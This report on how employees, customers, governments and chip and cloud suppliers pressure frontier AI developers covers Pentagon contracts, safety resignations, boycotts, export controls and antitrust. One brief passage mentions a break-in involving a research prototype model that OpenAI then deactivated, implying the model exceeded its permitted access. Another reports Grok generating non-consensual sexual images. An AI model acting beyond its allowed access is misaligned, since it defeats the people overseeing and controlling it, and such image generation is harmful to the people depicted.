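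On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google can't see how the military uses its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it can't enforce limits on that use. Google signed a classified deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

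Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that experts consider this wording unenforceable. Legal experts told Nolan that the US government can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into detailed pictures of people's lives. The Pentagon can also ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings.

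Employees had less influence than in 2018 for several reasons. The open letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, and a former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organize. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would achieve little and put its business at risk.

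A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that other DeepMind staff had also resigned or were preparing to.

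Others are trying to form a union. In May, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind in Britain supported the plan, according to Middle East Eye. They want Google to restore the 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop some of their work without leaving the company. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

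The talks did not satisfy the staff. On November 12, two unions asked a British government body to let them hold a ballot whose result would legally bind Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). In early December, Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon and said it would cover 1,200 employees.

Google would find it harder to remove a right to refuse military projects from a union agreement than from its own company principles. But winning the ballot would not create that right. Google described the unions' request as a request to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, so it might resist negotiating over military contracts even if it lost the ballot.

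### Resignations over safety

In 2024 the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI fell from about 30 to 16, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that those who left had not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling future systems, said on leaving in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

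OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he left, though some of its members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee that month, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. The departures may have encouraged OpenAI to create the committee, but the committee could only make recommendations, and the company had lost about 14 people who did the research. OpenAI also opposed a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, which Kokotajlo saw as a betrayal of earlier plans to use voluntary commitments as a model for laws.

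The next resignations were also uncoordinated. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week because she feared that advertising would lead ChatGPT to manipulate its users. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that month, so Sharma's departure evidently did not make it more cautious on that point.

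The public learns from a resignation that somebody with inside knowledge is worried, which may help lawmakers and journalists even if the company does nothing. But resigning is a limited way to change the company, because once Leike had left, OpenAI could not get him back by spending a little more on safety, and none of those who left had publicly offered to stay in return for a specific reform.

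### The letter from staff who stayed

In July 2026 many AI company employees raised similar worries without resigning. Their open letter warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

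More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One person who had talked to many of the signers said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to slow down later under rules that applied to everyone.

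This request suits the problem better than a resignation from one company, because it would slow all the developers together. It also asked little of the signers, since a chief executive can sign a letter like this without having to change anything. In May, researchers had discussed a conditional pledge to stop work, which would have put much more pressure on the companies but would have been far harder to get executives to sign.

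The break-in that preceded the letter led to a more definite change. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted one of the two models involved, a research prototype, and cut off researchers' access to it. It did this after learning what the model had done, without anyone having to refuse to work with the company.

### QuitGPT

Early in 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and more than 1.5 million people took part, according to OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal*. The campaign started before the deal and had other complaints, including a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a political fund supporting President Trump.

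The 1.5 million figure counts supporters, so we can't use it alone to calculate how much money OpenAI lost. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year. If only a tenth had been paying, it would have lost $36 million. If users of the free version left, OpenAI would save the cost of answering their questions but lose the chance to show them advertisements. Some of those who cancelled may have come back, as shoppers usually did within six weeks of bad news about a store. The best measure of the boycott would be the number of paying subscribers who cancelled and had not returned several months later.

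Customers who left ChatGPT for a company with stricter limits were tilting, with the usual drawback that they helped the other company grow.

In response to the wider backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, as Nolan reported in May. By then Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract included some kind of guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Google's contract had no such guarantee. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

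We could credit the backlash with this guarantee only if we knew that the version Altman apologized for lacked it. Even then, QuitGPT would be only one possible cause, because OpenAI staff had also objected to the deal and at least one senior employee had resigned over it.

### When the customer punishes caution

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer can also refuse a developer's products to pressure it to be less careful. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow all lawful uses instead, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 the Trump administration labeled the company a national security "supply chain risk", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon ordered the military and all defense contractors to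 stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

The government's pressure on Anthropic was better designed than anything AI safety campaigners have tried. The government asked for one specific change, which Anthropic could have made by signing a contract, and refusing put the company's business with every defense contractor at risk. Anthropic still refused, and in May Nolan reported that it was challenging the label in court.

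Anthropic could resist the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers, and the dispute did not prevent its record share sale in November. A small developer that sold mainly to defense contractors might have had to accept the terms or close.

The exclusion may have had more effect on Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Google's leaders could point to the legal and business risks of refusing. Both companies also had commercial reasons to sign, and Google had been moving back toward military work for years, so the threat of exclusion was probably only part of the reason they signed.

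Anthropic refused to supply its models to the Pentagon for uses it objected to, but it could not prevent the use of other developers' AI for those purposes. On May 1, the Pentagon named eight companies covered by agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The OpenAI and Google contracts both mention mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits did reappear in a weaker form.

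The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they have no say over a company's contract terms, and a military that depends on a supplier needs to know the supplier won't withdraw support during a war. This argument would be more convincing if the law clearly banned the uses Anthropic was worried about. As long as agencies can legally buy people's data and analyze it in bulk, a contract may be the only limit on this practice.

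### Whether safety researchers should work with developers

People who worry about AI disagree about whether safety researchers should take jobs or money from the companies building it. One objection is that their involvement makes a company look more responsible than it is. If a lawmaker asks whether a developer takes the dangers seriously, the developer can point to 30 respected researchers, even if managers ignore everything they recommend. Barocas and Hildebrandt list this unearned credibility among the risks of taking company money, along with becoming too dependent on a sponsor to refuse its demands.

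Employers can also interfere with what researchers publish. Google's lawyers made researchers change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper on language models, according to BusinessLIVE's description of an email that one of the researchers sent to colleagues in February 2021. Google said it was correcting legal terms that the researchers had used inaccurately. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about risks at OpenAI. He also warned that employees' opinions drift toward what the company rewards, so people who join to restrain a developer may end up believing that it should win the race.

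Researchers who leave an AI developer give up useful work there. Goldman notes that some of the best methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or helping to make biological weapons came from researchers who were mainly worried about future systems. Insiders also see problems before the public does. Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI and learned a lot there, though he wishes he had left sooner.

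Employees who stay may also fail to influence their company. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, and Google signed it anyway. But Google's staff got the company out of Project Maven in 2018, and they probably contributed more to its new research rules in 2021 than the academics who returned its money did.

A made-up example shows why a group of researchers may do better than one person. Suppose ten safety researchers each find one serious fault a year that nobody else would notice, and independent testing would find 20 more. If one of them resigns in protest, with a 2% chance of getting the company to allow the testing, the expected gain is 0.4 faults a year, less than the one that researcher would have found. If all ten say they will leave unless the company allows it, with a 40% chance of success, the expected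 gain is eight faults a year. The threat is worth making because this exceeds the expected loss of six faults a year from the 60% chance that they have to leave.

The better choice also depends on the company. A researcher has a lot to lose by leaving if they can test models before release, publish unwelcome results and point to a launch the company delayed because of those results. Someone whose manager has blocked three papers and who first sees each model on the day it goes on sale would give up very little. Researchers have the most bargaining power before they accept a job, when they can still ask for a contract that lets them publish and refuse particular projects.

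## Chip and cloud suppliers as a point of pressure

A frontier developer that lost its computing power could not train new models or serve its customers. A few companies supply most of that power, so they look better placed than anyone else to demand safety tests. But no chip maker or cloud company is known to have cut off a frontier developer's computing power because it judged the developer unsafe.

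### Who supplies whom

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) mostly use data centers owned by their parent companies. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which expresses computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main suppliers in late 2026 |
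|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Cerebras |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, which designs its own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta itself, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, using Nvidia chips |

OpenAI keeps adding suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years. Parekh (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to buy chips from Google, one of its main rivals, and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on Google's chip designs.

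Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. But TSMC could not easily single out a careless developer. It makes chips for designers such as Nvidia, which sell them to cloud companies, which rent them to many customers at once.

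A cloud company can stop serving a single developer, but other cloud companies may then supply the missing computing power. The five developers in the table together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI alone uses 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's share implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. If a company supplying 30% of Anthropic's computing power had withdrawn at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have needed to replace about 360,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% to 3% of the world's supply. Other customers were already using most of those chips, so Anthropic would have had to outbid them or wait for new data centers.

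### Why suppliers rarely refuse

The suppliers depend on the developers too. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor site's count of signed contracts for AI computing power, puts OpenAI's contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. All $300 billion of Oracle's contracts in the count are with OpenAI. If Oracle turned OpenAI away over safety, it would have to find other customers for its largest order. Amazon's refusal to host Parler and Microsoft's refusal to serve an Israeli military unit cost those companies almost nothing by comparison.

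Several suppliers have also invested in the developers or lent them money. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to a Reuters report in KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Broadcom agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with debt instead of cash, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom might never collect that debt if it took the chips away and Anthropic failed.

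These agreements show that suppliers can attach conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity it delivers. A revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to release models sooner, whereas a safety condition might require it to delay. None of the published conditions that Rijo describes concerns safety tests, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts before publishing them, so they could contain other conditions.

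Long contracts make refusal harder still. About 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in Anthropic's September prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Broadcom also cannot cancel its chip leases unless there is a default. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. If Amazon stopped service without a reason the contract allowed, it could therefore lose at least $110 billion in promised payments, and Anthropic could sue it. A supplier that wants a safety condition needs to ask for it before signing.

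Google, Amazon and Microsoft build rival models, which does give them one motive to refuse to supply other AI developers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier that cited poor testing as its reason for refusing might therefore really want to keep chips for itself or win customers from a rival.

### Three cases that come close

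In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a supercomputer with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could take the computer back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract contained such a clause.

SpaceX may not need the clause, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Anthropic's filings as described by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. By then Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling would lose SpaceX about $9.3 billion if it needed three months to find another customer. SpaceX told regulators it could easily redeploy the chips, but one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of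 its revenue in the third quarter.

Musk's threat has serious faults as a safety condition. Anthropic cannot know which actions would count as harming humanity, so it cannot tell what to change. Musk also said SpaceX might want the chips back if computing power became scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX gave notice in 2027, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or scarcity. SpaceX also owns a developer that received a much lower grade than Anthropic in the AI Safety Index.

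Microsoft came closer to a real safety check in 2025, while preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 on its Azure cloud. Its testers spent July trying to make the model misbehave, and a source called some of their early reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft limited the model to a private preview instead of offering it to every customer. When it later released Grok 4 more widely, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI for a month on responsible design and tested the model for safety.

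Microsoft was deciding whether to sell xAI's Grok 4, not whether to supply the chips to train it. xAI could still sell the model directly. Microsoft can also add its own filters to models on Azure, so its customers could have received a safer product without xAI changing what it sold elsewhere.

Apple made a more forceful threat in January 2026, after Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. It asked xAI for a plan to improve moderation, rejected an update as insufficient, and warned that it could remove the app. xAI made further changes and Apple accepted a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

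Apple's rejection of the first update is good evidence that Apple influenced the second. But Apple was not the only source of pressure, since Senator Wyden's office published a letter in which three senators urged Apple and Google to remove the app. The change covered only one harmful feature, and xAI's overall safety grade still fell in July, so neither Apple's demand nor Microsoft's tests had made the company more careful in general.

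### Checking customers and attaching conditions

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed rules for cloud companies similar to those that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A company that rented out enough computing power to train a frontier model would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report the most worrying cases to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) added that cloud companies could help verify what developers report and, in some cases, enforce rules by limiting access to computing power.

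In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned little about OpenAI or Anthropic from that rule, because both are American. Suppliers know who these developers are but not how carefully they test their models.

A cloud company that cannot read a customer's files, as Microsoft could not in the Israeli case, could rely on an independent evaluator instead. Suppose the company delivers another 100 megawatts to a developer every three months. Under the contract, it could hold back the next delivery until the evaluator confirmed that it had tested the developer's latest model. Existing customers would keep their service, and the developer would know how to get its next delivery.

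The developer might instead sign with a cloud company that has no such condition. A supplier can reduce this risk by offering something in return, such as earlier access to new chips. Otherwise the condition will work well only if most large suppliers adopt it, and they may do so only if a government requires it.

### What chip export controls have achieved

US restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the closest thing to a large-scale test of denying computing power. They began in October 2022, and the government has since tightened and relaxed them several times. Their main aim was to limit China's military and surveillance capabilities, not to make Chinese developers test their models. A government can also punish suppliers that break the rules, which a private boycott cannot do.

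Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

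The three-month gap does not measure how much the controls slowed China, because without them Chinese developers might have been level with the Americans or ahead. Factors other than chip supply also contribute to the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind despite Amazon's enormous supply of chips. Benchmark scores also do not measure how many customers a developer can serve, which depends on its chips too. Leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be wider.

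Chinese companies have found several partial substitutes for American chips:

- **Domestic chips.** Huawei makes AI chips in China, though they have generally been less powerful than Nvidia's best.
- **Efficiency.** DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained a model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed to meet the first US rules. DeepSeek's engineers reorganized the calculations so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other. It put the cost of the final training at $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research.
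- **Distillation.** This means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so that the developer benefits from a rival's computing power as well as its own.

In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, chip suppliers alone cannot keep a developer from catching up, because it can distill its rivals' public products.

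There is no evidence that the controls made Chinese developers safer. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's grades in the AI Safety Index fell between December 2025 and July 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's did not improve. We can't blame these grades on the controls either, since Mistral and xAI could buy American chips and both got an F. The controls gave Chinese companies no reason to improve, because a company that tested every model faced the same restrictions as one that tested none.

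American export controls on chips gave Chinese companies a reason to depend less on American suppliers. A private refusal could have the same effect on an American developer. Anthropic is already planning its own data centers for commercial reasons, and a dispute with a cloud company would make that plan more attractive. The supplier would have less influence in the next dispute.

### How far better methods can replace chips

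Computing power may matter less than the size of these contracts suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

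This is a problem for rules that use the size of a training run to decide which models need checking. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations to the government. A cloud company that applied the same threshold in 2026 would have missed most of Anthropic's new models. Suppliers could instead apply their conditions to every large developer, whatever the size of each training run.

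Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers can match a model with one sixth of the calculations a year later. At that rate, the delay from having less computing power is:

delay in years = log(how many times less computing power) ÷ log(6)

A developer with half its usual computing power could train an equally good model about 4.6 months later than planned. With a tenth, the delay would be about 15 months. These estimates assume that the developer's methods keep improving at the same pace. That is optimistic, because researchers need computing power to try out new ideas, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A supplier's refusal could therefore delay a developer for longer than these estimates, but would probably not stop it while its rivals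 kept publishing ideas and selling models it could learn from.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

American law usually lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognized this right in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. If Oracle decided by itself to supply only developers that allow independent tests, it would probably be safe from an antitrust claim, provided it kept to its existing contracts. The main exception is for a company that refuses to deal in order to gain or protect a monopoly. Google would have to be more careful than Oracle, because it sells models that compete with its customers' models.

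The antitrust risk is much greater when suppliers act together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include joint boycotts. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to rent no chips to any developer that scored below 60 on a safety test. Together they control much of the supply, and they also build their own models, so a developer that scored 58 could argue that its rivals had agreed to shut it out.

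A safety motive may not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. In 1986 it ruled against Indiana dentists who said they were protecting patients by jointly refusing to send X-rays to insurers. Cloud companies would have a better argument if their agreement gave customers reliable information about safety, but they might still lose.

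Investors face a similar risk. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had worked together to use their shares to reduce coal production. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in August 2025. Ordinary citizens have more freedom to boycott, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the Constitution protected a civil rights boycott of shops in Mississippi. A consumer boycott such as QuitGPT is much safer legally than a joint refusal by three cloud companies.

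Suppliers can lawfully end up with the same rule. An independent body could publish a safety standard, and each supplier could decide separately whether to require it. The suppliers would have to avoid discussing their decisions with each other, since a court could treat that as evidence of an agreement. They can also jointly ask the government to make the standard compulsory, because antitrust law generally protects joint requests for legislation.

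### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the country.

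The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favorably the same day. Amodei saw the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting safety work.

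The subscribers will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, not just a shared opinion. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes a binding slowdown look less likely. Anthropic's training delay could help either side, since a company may lawfully slow down by itself, but the subscribers could argue that Anthropic was carrying out its part of a deal. No ruling or settlement had been publicly reported by early December.

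The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But even an unsuccessful lawsuit may discourage private cooperation, because a cloud company's lawyers could cite it as a reason not to discuss safety conditions with other suppliers. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on which safety standards suppliers could discuss would reduce this risk without letting them agree on prices or divide up customers.
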